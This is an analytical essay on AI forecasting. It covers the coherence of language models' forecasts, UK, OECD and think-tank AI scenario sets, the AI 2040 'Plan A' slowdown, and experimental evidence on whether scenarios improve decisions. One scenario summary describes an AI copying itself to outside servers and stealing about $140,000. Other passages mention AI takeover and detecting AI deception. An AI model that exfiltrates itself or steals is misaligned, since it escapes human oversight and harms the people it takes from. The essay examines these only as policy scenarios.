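Those models are now two years old. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, some of them newer, on forecasts of stock returns. They measured incoherence by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. The profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the most coherent model to 20% for the least. It rose when they added questions about two stocks jointly. Conditional forecasts depend on such joint probabilities. Giving the most coherent model a relevant news headline also made its answers less consistent.

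Coherent forecasts can still be wrong about what a policy would do. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) compares AI models on forecasting sales and on estimating the effect of changing a product's price. When shops had set prices in response to demand, more data improved the sales forecasts but not the estimates of the price effect. Judging models by forecast accuracy alone could therefore favour those that were worst at estimating that effect. A good record on ordinary forecasting questions is thus weak evidence that a forecaster, human or machine, can predict what a government policy will achieve.

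## Scenario sets for AI

A forecaster who answers a question about one policy has to imagine the rest of the future, and two members of the same panel may imagine very different ones. A scenario set describes these futures in advance. Its writers choose several conditions that matter, such as how fast AI improves and whether governments cooperate, and describe a few futures that combine them in different ways. Readers can then ask what they would do in each future without first agreeing on which is most likely.

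Varying the conditions together helps because the effect of one often depends on the others. A shortage of chips might make AI safer by slowing its progress, or less safe by pushing businesses towards cheap models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the British government's latest set, has one scenario of each kind.

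### From 32 combinations to five stories

The office built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They started with five "critical uncertainties", factors that were important and hard to predict: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

Next they checked every pair of outcomes and removed any combination containing a pair that was implausible or contradictory. This technique, called morphological analysis, saves work because there are only 40 pairs to check, and rejecting one removes eight combinations. Thirteen combinations survived, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, rather than most likely.

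The June 2026 update has six uncertainties because the office now treats job losses separately from how widely people use AI. It scores each one from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Wide access to AI | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
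| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores divide the scenarios into three groups. In the first two scenarios, progress has slowed by 2030, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the next two, progress has continued, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029.

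Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy show why capability alone is a poor guide to the consequences. AI is equally capable in both, but unemployment is stable in the first and reaches recession levels in the second. However, the other five scores all differ, so readers can't tell which difference is responsible. Job losses are also one of the scores, so the office assumed high displacement in Transformation Economy and wrote a plausible story to fit, rather than deriving the unemployment from a model.

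The five scenarios also cover very few of the 15,625 possible combinations of six factors with five levels each. Only Take-Off has a capability score above 3, and it also has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation. The office's reason is that safety measures tend to lag further behind when AI improves quickly. But none of the scenarios shows AI surpassing experts while people keep it under control. A reader who knew only these five might conclude that this is impossible.

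### A warning that loses its condition

The Government Office for Science says its AI scenarios leave out any UK government policy intervention, so that officials can test a policy against futures that don't already include it. It also says it doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

A third assumption, given in an annex, is that neither regulation nor public backlash prevents the events described in any of the five scenarios. This is a substantial assumption, because several of the scenarios include mass protests or populist campaigns against AI. It is as easy to miss as the caption on the April 2025 timelines.

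The scenarios do not fully keep to the assumption of no UK policy either. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, agree on safety standards for the most capable AI, so the UK government has presumably acted. Officials who used this scenario to test whether the UK should join such an agreement would be starting from a world in which it already has.

One of the office's key findings is that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm "without government intervention". A summary can easily omit that condition, and the finding then sounds like an official prediction of disaster.

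Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI develops as it does in Transformation Economy, and that if it does, the chance of recession-level unemployment is 80% with no government response and 30% with a good one. The overall chance of such unemployment by this route is then 24% without a response and 9% with a good one. Someone who treats the scenario as a prediction will greatly overestimate the danger. They may also miss the 15-point difference the government can make, which is why the scenario leaves policy out.

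If ministers read the scenario, reform taxes and retraining, and unemployment stays low, critics may make the opposite mistake and say that the scientists were wrong. The scenario described what would happen without those reforms, so low unemployment after them doesn't contradict it.

The missing condition is more complicated for the existential harm, because a British government could do everything in its power and still not prevent it. The danger is greatest in Take-Off, where an American partnership of companies and government controls the leading AI and neglects safety because China is close behind. "Without government intervention" is therefore much less reassuring here than for unemployment, since the governments that would have to intervene are mainly the American and Chinese ones.

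The proportion of scenarios with a bad outcome is also not a probability, because it depends on which scenarios are included. Unemployment reaches recession levels or worse in two of the five, but that doesn't imply a 40% chance. The office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and a change made for balance can alter the proportion of bad outcomes without any new evidence about jobs.

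The office itself sometimes encourages this kind of reading. It looks for themes that recur across most or all of the scenarios, and describes some of them as "expected" or "likely" despite giving no likelihoods. One such finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. This is almost certainly true, but the scenarios are not evidence for it, because the office built it into all of them by defining even the lowest capability score as AI substantially more capable than today's.

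### The OECD and the Centre for Future Generations

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, varies far fewer conditions in its scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It rates the AI in each on nine kinds of ability, from language and creativity to handling objects, and adds variants such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI".

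The four scenarios differ in how capable AI has become by 2030, whatever the cause. A funding collapse, a war or a treaty could each produce the stall, but the consequences for a government would be very different. For example, a war over Taiwan would disrupt the chip supply, which a treaty could leave intact. Anyone planning for one of these causes has to add it to the scenario.

Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence up to October 2025 couldn't rule out any of the four scenarios. That conclusion is now out of date for the first scenario, in which AI in 2030 is at roughly the level of late 2025. If the time horizon has been doubling every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, it has grown about elevenfold since October 2025. Progress could still stall, but at a much higher level than that of late 2025.

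The scenario set with the most conditions comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Its *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells five stories with two endings each. In a separate explanation of its method, the Centre says its researchers listed 25 factors and turned nine of them into yes-or-no questions. These include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether a reliable method exists for aligning very advanced AI, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have signed a binding agreement restricting development.

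Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types and settled on five stories. For example, they discarded combinations with an arms race but no automated AI research, because they doubted that governments would treat AI as a security priority without the rapid progress that automation would bring.

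The researchers also left out futures in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They considered these futures plausible but excluded them as less useful to policymakers. That is a reasonable choice for a set meant to expose problems, but it means that the number of scenarios in which open models lead to disaster partly reflects the researchers' decisions about what to show.

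The researchers left job losses out of the nine factors because these depend largely on how autonomous AI is. They also left out a global economic crisis and a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply, which they considered "upstream" because they matter through their effects on the other factors. Leaving these out made sense because it avoided duplication. The researchers included both events when they wrote the stories, but someone who read only the list of nine would think that the Centre had ignored two of the largest threats to AI forecasts.

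In The Plateau, trade conflict and disappointing products cut off funding for new data centres. One company then makes a last, very large training run. In one ending the run fails and AI stocks collapse, and in the other it succeeds and investors return. In Arms Race, China either invades Taiwan in 2028, after which chip factories and data centres come under attack, or blockades the island and reaches an uneasy truce with the United States.

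Diplomacy shows how much the wording of a halt matters. After an AI copies itself to outside servers and steals about $140,000, the United States and China eventually agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but not from developing them in private. In the ending called Unstable Pause, AI therefore keeps improving inside the companies while the public sees little of it. A forecaster who had assumed "no pause" would struggle to say whether the assumption had failed.

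In the other ending, Licensed Utopia, a treaty limits how capable private companies' models can be, and the member countries vote on when to raise the limit. Both endings follow the same agreement between the United States and China. The main difference is that in one, researchers find a way to detect deception by AI, while in the other, they make little progress on alignment. The agreement gives researchers more time, but its value depends on a technical result that governments can't guarantee.

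| | UK | OECD | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Six factors, from capability to cooperation | How far AI capabilities advance | Nine yes-or-no conditions, plus events in the stories |
| What all the scenarios share | No new UK policy; regulation and backlash don't prevent the outcome; AI keeps improving | AI is at least about as capable as in late 2025 | Leading companies remain free to develop stronger AI through 2027 |
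| Funding collapse | A market correction in 2028 in two scenarios, but no collapse | Not part of the definitions | Yes, in The Plateau |
| War | Conflict in East Asia cuts the chip supply in Open Frontier | Not part of the definitions | Yes, in one ending of Arms Race |
| Binding halt | No | Not part of the definitions | A binding limit in Licensed Utopia, but not a complete halt |

The market correction in the UK's Slow Burn scenario is mild. Many start-ups collapse, but the large technology companies cope and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. The Plateau is a better test of how officials' plans would survive a real funding collapse. Neither the UK nor the Centre tests a ban on all frontier development in its stories about government action, although a growing number of people are calling for one. The UK office suggests adding unexpected shocks to its scenarios, and a ban would be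 a good one to add.

Some of the same people also worked on more than one of the three sets. Hobbs and Docherty contributed to the Centre's scenarios, Hobbs advised on the UK update, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre's 20 experts. All three sets include both a marked slowdown and a dramatic acceleration, but because of this overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if it came from three separate groups.

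A wide range of scenarios can become too narrow within months. In the UK's fastest scenario, AI surpasses experts at nearly everything from 2029. Five months after the UK scenarios came out, Lifland and colleagues thought AI might well be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. A department that has tested a policy against all five UK scenarios hasn't tested it against that forecast.

### One path with a fork

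Some scenario writers follow a single path in much greater detail. The two endings of *AI 2027* share everything up to the decision whether to slow down, so readers can see what the writers think this one decision would change. Readers can't do this with the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, because too many conditions differ between them. But both endings of *AI 2027* are conditional on everything before the decision, so if events depart from the story early on, neither ending may be much use.

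The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes its main path, Plan A, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Plan A relies on what Axios describes as a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would develop AI gradually. The companies would have to disclose everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the plan a wish list and a road map, showing what would happen if governments took the advice.

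The two dates can be read as one forecast under two conditions:

- If governments take no decisive action, superintelligence arrives in 2030.
- If the United States and China carry out Plan A, it arrives in 2040.

On this reading, *AI 2040* puts superintelligence later than *AI 2027* mostly because it rests on a different assumption about governments. The scenario is therefore consistent with the group's expectation of superintelligence within a few years, and the group has not become more relaxed about timelines.

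To get an unconditional forecast, readers need the probability that governments will act. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right course even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen, which suggests that the probability is low. If there is a 10% chance of Plan A and a 90% chance of no decisive action, the median arrival year for superintelligence stays at 2030. The average is 2031, but superintelligence doesn't arrive that year on either path.

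The two dates, unlike a pair of prices from conditional markets, describe the same imagined world with and without the action. The ten-year gap between them is therefore the writers' estimate of what Plan A would achieve.

The two dates are also different kinds of claim. The first is a forecast about technology that new evidence can change, while the second is mostly a choice, because governments in the scenario decide how long to wait. If superintelligence would now arrive in 2028 without government action, governments would have to delay it by twelve years instead of ten to reach the 2040 date in the title, which would make the plan harder to carry out.

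The forecast for 2040 depends on governments adopting the plan and on the plan working. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that limits on huge computing clusters could fail if researchers published a much more efficient way of training AI. Another commenter replied that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms, but the critic still wanted legal penalties for spreading such discoveries. If governments adopted Plan A but couldn't enforce it, it might delay superintelligence by only a few years, so a full forecast needs at least a third branch.

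In the discussion, a supporter of tighter limits on chip supply thought these could often cause a delay of 15 to 30 years on their own, while algorithms continued to improve. *AI 2040* also outlines a stricter alternative, Plan S, which one of its writers thought might be better than Plan A. "Government action" could therefore mean anything from a few years' delay to several decades, and the second date applies only to the version of it in the main story.

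### Whether to attach probabilities

None of the three institutions gives probabilities for its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the future of AI is too uncertain for this, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress. A guess such as 23% for Take-Off would look like a measurement.

The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted readers to take each future seriously and discuss the decisions that could lead to it, instead of asking which was most probable. A minister who hears that a scenario has a 5% chance may stop reading, even if the country is least prepared for that scenario. Publishing a probability can also start an argument about the number, which takes time away from preparation.

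The UK's five scenarios also overlap, while the law of total probability requires mutually exclusive cases. The office expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios and perhaps to move from one to another, so giving them probabilities that add up to 100% would make no sense.

The Government Office for Science goes further, arguing that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That claim is too strong, because data can reduce uncertainty about the pace of AI. METR's measurements in 2026, for example, changed what several forecasters expected for 2027. The claim is more convincing for questions such as how the public would react to mass unemployment.

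The main argument for assigning probabilities to scenarios is that readers will otherwise supply their own, often without noticing. Some will treat all five scenarios as equally likely. Others will choose the one in the middle or the one they remember best. The people who built the sets also made some judgements of likelihood when they discarded combinations they found implausible.

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care, for example, treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption when it adapted the office's scenarios for its own planning, and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This gave slow progress a probability of zero in the exercise. That looks like a sensible bet on the technology, but it also removed the only two scenarios with a market correction, one of which was the only scenario in which conflict cuts the supply of chips. The department's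 tests therefore assumed that neither would happen. If the office had put even a rough probability on the slow path, the department would have had to explain why it was ignoring that path.

The office could attach probabilities to the three capability paths, since AI in 2030 can be on only one of them if the boundaries are clear. Experts can estimate probabilities of this kind, as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues did for slow, moderate and rapid progress. Their estimates may be wrong, and many AI forecasters would give rapid progress a much higher probability, but readers can at least see the disagreement and choose whom to believe. The office could publish dated probabilities from several forecasters for the paths and none for the five stories.

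Many decisions don't need an exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage in Take-Off but none in the other scenarios. It is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%, so officials who put that chance at 10% and officials who put it at 60% can agree to buy it. They need to argue about the probability only if some of them think it is below 5%.

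## Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgement

The institutions that publish AI scenarios hope that readers will become less sure of any one future, prepare for several and so make better decisions. Researchers can test this by giving scenarios to some people and not to others. They have rarely done so, although governments have planned with scenarios since the 1950s. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, all with students. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, still described experiments on the subject as "extremely rare".

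### Confidence

People tend to be overconfident about their forecasts. The ranges they think are 90% likely to contain the right answer are usually too narrow, and the answer falls outside them much more than one time in ten. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker tested whether scenarios would help. MBA students forecast quantities related to strategic issues they chose, such as a profit margin or a market share, and gave a 90% range around each forecast. After a scenario exercise, they gave wider ranges.

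In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 students read one scenario, two or none, and then forecast a quantity such as Chicago's murder rate or the world's population over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios didn't make students less confident than reading one.

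The two results conflict less than they seem to. Schoemaker looked at the width of people's ranges, whereas Kuhn and Sniezek also asked people how confident they were, and that rating rose. Their separate measure of uncertainty depended on how many scenarios people read and of what type. Someone who has just read two scenarios about Chicago may well feel better informed about its murder rate, and so more confident, while also seeing that the rate could rise or fall further than they had thought.

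Phadnis and colleagues point out two other differences. Schoemaker had no comparison group, so the MBA students may have widened their ranges simply because they had spent longer thinking. They were also familiar with their subjects, whereas a psychology student who knows little about population growth might gain confidence from almost any information.

Neither result shows whether the forecasts became more accurate. Kuhn and Sniezek's forecasts run into the 2040s, so nobody can fully score them yet. Widening a range that was too narrow is an improvement, but anyone can avoid overconfidence by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

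Phadnis and colleagues tested experienced professionals instead of students. They ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, which wanted advice on investments in highways, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included owners of freight companies, transport executives and government planners. For the first two workshops, each expert judged the investments a few days before the workshop, after a morning spent on a single scenario, and again after hearing about all the scenarios.

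At an ocean port, 69% of the judgements changed by the end of the day, but average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after. At a state transport department, 55% of the judgements changed, and the share that experts called "highly certain" was 46% both before and after. Confidence rose in some judgements and fell in others, and the changes cancelled out. The agencies wanted everybody's advice, so this study had no control group either. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that scenarios correct overconfidence in professionals.

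### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one bias to offset another. Overconfident people give too little probability to extreme outcomes. A detailed story about an extreme outcome makes it seem more likely than it should, which raises their estimate.

The second bias is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone, but people often judge that they are. In the best-known example, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

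Some critics argue that a reader who sees both options side by side may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", in which case it makes sense to rate "feminist bank teller" as more likely. That objection doesn't apply to a test that Tversky and Kahneman ran on 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982, because each forecaster saw only one version of the question. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, although the second group's scenario is only one way the first group's event could happen.

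The forecasters in the first group could have thought of an invasion of Poland, or of any other crisis, but apparently most didn't. The story supplied a cause, which made the outcome easier to believe. AI scenarios work in the same way. Many readers will find "China blockades Taiwan in 2028, and the resulting shortage of chips halts new training runs" more convincing than "A shortage of chips halts new training runs in 2028". Yet the version with the blockade must be less likely, because a shortage could have other causes.

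If Schoemaker is right, this error could be useful. Suppose an extreme outcome has a 10% chance and a manager gives it 3%. A vivid scenario that raises the manager's estimate to 9% corrects most of the underestimate. But a more vivid one might raise it to 30%, and the writer has no way of knowing how vivid to make the scenario.

Schoemaker's proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Phadnis and colleagues used a different kind of scenario exercise and didn't find wider uncertainty, and Derbyshire and colleagues report that their own similar experiment didn't reproduce Schoemaker's finding. After Schoemaker objected to their account of the evidence, Derbyshire and colleagues agreed that the 1993 paper didn't directly test the conjunction fallacy as an explanation, and that no single experiment could refute that explanation.

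### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

Working through a set of scenarios can make each one seem more likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to work through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. The futures were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have totalled no more than 100%, but after the exercises the specialists' totals were well over that. Like the mechanics who gave more weight to a car fault when a diagram split it in two, the specialists found more reasons to believe in each possibility as they looked at it more closely, and they didn't lower the probabilities of the others enough to compensate.

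Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the scenario exercises inflated their probabilities more. Foxes are willing to consider stories that hedgehogs can dismiss for not fitting their big idea, and after considering several, they may judge each one too likely.

Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an expert assigns probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then reads a story about each and raises them to 40%, 50% and 60%. These add up to 150%, and dividing each by 1.5 gives 27%, 33% and 40%. The rescaled figures are coherent, but they make rapid progress the most likely path. If the expert learned nothing new about AI and the story about rapid progress was just the best written, the original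 figures were better. An institution that wants probabilities for its scenarios should therefore collect them both before and after forecasters read the stories, and ask about any large change.

### Choices

Although the transport experts' average confidence stayed the same, their advice tended to shift in line with the scenario they had studied. By lunchtime, each expert had studied only one scenario, which the researchers had assigned at random within each type of organisation. At the port, when an investment was useful in the expert's scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When the investment was wasteful in that scenario, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall.

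The experts had begun to favour investments that suited the one scenario they had studied, which had been assigned to them at random. Persuasive colleagues may have caused part of this effect, because the researchers classified each investment as useful or wasteful by the votes of the same group that had discussed it. But people who read *AI 2027* and no other scenario are in much the same position as those experts were after studying a single scenario.

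Experts who began with the highest level of confidence changed their judgements less often. At the port, 37% of their judgements changed after one scenario, compared with 71% of all judgements. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that such experts may discount a scenario that conflicts with what they already expect. Another explanation is that someone already certain that an investment is a good idea can't become more favourable to it.

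In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. Their options ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure without saying how to spend it, the most flexible. The experts chose specific projects 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% of the time after working with all the scenarios. Their support for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

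That is a sizeable shift for one day's work, but the scenarios may not have caused all of it. The questionnaire stated how flexible each option was, and the experts may have realised what kind of answer a scenario workshop was meant to produce. The statistical test also treated the 351 choices as independent, although each expert made 13 of them, so the result is less certain than the published significance level suggests.

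*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) makes a comparison closer to the choice facing an institution that publishes on AI. All participants used a computer tool to explore a large set of options and then recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and a very uncertain future. The tool presented the future as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other.

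Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which perform well across the whole range of possible futures even if they are best in none. Gong and colleagues attribute this difference largely to the scenario group paying more attention to worst-case futures. Extra time spent thinking about the future can't explain the result, because the forecast group was thinking about it too.

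### When a robust choice is the better one

Whether this counts as an improvement in judgement depends on the decision-maker's goals. Suppose the managers of a fishery must choose between a high and a low fishing quota. The high quota earns much more if the fish stock is healthy, but very little if the stock is fragile.

| | Stock is healthy (80%) | Stock is fragile (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
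| High quota | £100 million | £10 million | £82 million |
| Low quota | £70 million | £70 million | £70 million |

The low quota is the robust choice, and it costs £12 million on average. A government that manages a hundred separate fisheries should probably choose the high quota for most of them, because the gains in the healthy ones will outweigh the losses in the fragile ones. A village with one fishery might sensibly choose the low quota, since its people couldn't live on £10 million and the higher average wouldn't help them.

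The low quota also makes more sense if nobody knows the probabilities. It gives the higher average if the chance of a fragile stock is above one in three. If experts' estimates of that chance range from 5% to 60%, the managers can't tell which quota is better on average, but they know they could lose at most £30 million by choosing the low quota, compared with £60 million by choosing the high one.

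Gong and colleagues' finding therefore suggests that scenarios help people who want to avoid disaster or who don't trust the odds, but may hurt people who want the highest average return. If the forecast group had already given disasters the right weight rather than neglecting them, the scenario group gave them too much.

Many decisions about AI resemble the village's, because a country will go through the arrival of very advanced AI only once and can't offset a catastrophe with successes elsewhere. But a robust policy still costs money, since a government that prepares for mass unemployment, a chip shortage and an AI takeover will spend some of its budget preparing for at least two events that may never happen.

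Leaving funds uncommitted is useful if planners will learn something important before they have to spend them, but it also delays construction. Phadnis and colleagues note that American civil engineers rated the country's roads as poor at the time. The experts who still wanted specific projects by the end of the day may have learned just as much from the scenarios as the others and concluded that construction shouldn't be delayed.

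### Asking people whether they decided well

Researchers who want to know whether scenarios improve decisions, rather than just change them, have usually asked the decision-makers themselves. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) compared scenario planning with traditional strategic planning tools in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. It found that scenario planning had a more positive effect on decision quality, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated this quality themselves.

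Meissner and Wulf's other result is more convincing. They found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, people may approve a plan described as saving 200 of 600 jobs but reject the same plan described as losing 400 of them. Researchers can detect this bias without relying on anyone's opinion, because identical facts should lead to identical choices. Less framing bias doesn't guarantee better decisions, since a person can make the same bad choice under both descriptions.

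Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023) studied engineering decisions in *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*. Their participants were 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students. Each had ten minutes to choose between two product concepts based on their finances and environmental impact, then filled in a questionnaire about the decision. They did this again with two new concepts, and this time 28 of the 47 also received two future scenarios for each concept.

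The scenario group's ratings improved relative to the control group's on six of seven aspects of decision-making, such as considering uncertainty and having clear criteria, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The strongest result was on whether people felt they understood the context of the decision, where the gap was 0.53 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (p = 0.063). But most of that gap came from the control group, whose rating fell by 0.42 points, while the scenario group's rose by only 0.11. Doing the exercise twice seems to have lowered the ratings of people who had no scenarios, though in a group of 19 the fall could easily have been chance.

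Only the consideration of alternative solutions got worse. Parolin and colleagues suggest that people who had more to read in the same ten minutes had less time to look for other options. A minister who receives a long set of AI scenarios the day before a decision could have the same problem.

Parolin and colleagues conclude that scenarios tend to produce higher-quality decisions. Their data don't support this. The sample is small and, more importantly, participants rated their own decisions, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "My decision making was transparent". After reading a thoughtful scenario, people may believe they decided more carefully even if they chose the worse product.

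### Decisions with a known best answer

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) showed 68 business students the weekly demand for six phones and tablets over 20 weeks. The students forecast demand for the following week and then decided how many of each product to make, up to a total of 750 units. Goodwin and colleagues had generated the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units a week, so they knew the best possible forecast and could calculate how good each production plan was.

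They divided the students at random into three groups. One saw only past demand. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, either mildly or strongly worded. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described good reviews and favourable economic conditions, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Chance of meeting all demand for a product | Expected total sales (units) |
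|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 44.9% | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 42.2% | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 42.6% | 643 |

The students who read scenarios made forecasts with errors about 40% larger, and their production plans were worse on both measures. All three groups would have done better with the simplest possible plan, making 125 units of every product, which would have given expected sales of 696 units and a 50% chance of meeting demand for each product. When Goodwin and colleagues replaced the students' forecasts with those of a computer program and adjusted the production plans to match, the difference between the groups was no longer significant, so the scenarios had made the plans worse by making the forecasts worse.

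People who look at a graph of past demand tend to read too much into the last point. In this experiment, when demand had ended 10 units above its average, students without scenarios typically forecast about 11 units too high, and students with scenarios about 15. Goodwin and colleagues think the students paid attention to whichever scenario seemed to explain the latest change, such as the favourable reviews after a good week or the supplier's problems after a bad one, and ignored the other.

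Scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. Only 6 of the 408 estimates implied more variation in demand than there really was. Yet the students who had read scenarios rated them useful for making forecasts, at 4.4 out of 5 in the mild group and 4.3 in the strong group, even though the scenarios had made their forecasts worse on average. This is a serious problem for any study that relies on people's own ratings of their decisions, including those by Meissner and Wulf and by Parolin and colleagues.

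However, the experiment's design put scenarios at a strong disadvantage. Demand never depended on the reviews or the supplier, so the stories contained no useful information and the best response was to ignore them. A real dispute with a supplier might stop production, and a manager who had read about it would then be better prepared than one who had seen only a graph. Goodwin and colleagues showed that irrelevant stories can mislead people, but they didn't test whether relevant ones help. Their students were also forecasting one week ahead, whereas organisations mostly use scenarios for decisions that will matter for years.

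Other experiments have also found problems with presenting opposite scenarios together. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Schnaars and Topol in which optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios made people more confident in their sales forecasts but no more accurate. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast what would happen if a particular scenario came true. Those who had also seen an opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. There is no logical reason for this, because the consequences of a boom are the same whether or not someone has also described a slump.

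The same effect could influence readers of AI scenarios. Someone who reads the British government's Take-Off scenario straight after Slow Burn may expect more dramatic consequences from it than someone who reads it alone. An institution could easily check for this by varying the order of its scenarios or giving some readers only one.

### Plausible, probable and surprising futures

A newer experiment concerns how people write scenarios rather than how they react to them. Scenario writers often ask experts for extreme but plausible outcomes, as the British government's office did for AI. They say "plausible" rather than "probable" to get people to think beyond what they already expect. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the choice of word makes a difference.

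The participants were 264 people with university degrees, recruited through an online platform. They were shown diagrams of the causes of COVID-19 deaths in England and of house prices in the UK. Each person saw the current figure and gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year ahead. Depending on their group, participants were told to give values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising".

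Changing one word roughly doubled the range of house prices that people considered. The average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 in the "probable" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £193,000 in the "surprising" group. For COVID-19 deaths, the "surprising" range was again much wider, and the "plausible" and "probable" ranges did not differ significantly. More complicated diagrams, which the researchers had expected to widen the ranges, made no significant difference.

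Wider ranges are better only if the narrower ones left out plausible outcomes. Derbyshire and colleagues measured how much people widened their estimates but did not check those estimates against what happened. Participants who were told to be surprising may have named bigger numbers just to follow the instruction. They were also members of the public working alone for about 20 minutes, whereas scenario writers are usually experts who spend days in discussion.

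Even so, the result suggests one reason why, within months, forecasters expected faster progress than the British government's fastest AI scenario described. If experts take "plausible" to mean "probable", their most extreme scenario will be close to the limit of what they already expect. If the scenario writers had also asked for a surprising pace of progress, they might have included a faster scenario.

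### What a better experiment would measure

The experiments give fairly good evidence that scenarios change what people notice and choose, but much weaker evidence that scenarios improve those choices. Only Goodwin and colleagues compared decisions with a known best answer, and their scenarios could only make those decisions worse.

A fairer version would use simulated markets in which demand sometimes collapses, and scenarios that sometimes describe the reason. Suppose a collapse happens in one case out of ten. If readers of scenarios lose £2 million by overreacting in each of the nine ordinary cases but save £30 million in the tenth because they were prepared, they gain £12 million overall. If being prepared saves them only £10 million, they lose £8 million overall. Testing only ordinary cases would therefore make scenarios look harmful, while testing only collapses would overstate their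 value.

None of the experiments described here used scenarios about AI, but AI would be a convenient subject because it changes fast enough for researchers to score forecasts after a year, instead of waiting until the 2040s. Researchers could give some officials a set of scenarios, others a table of dated probabilities and a third group both, then ask all of them to forecast AI progress over the next year. They should also ask the officials to choose between specific policies, because reading scenarios might make their forecasts worse but their preparations better.

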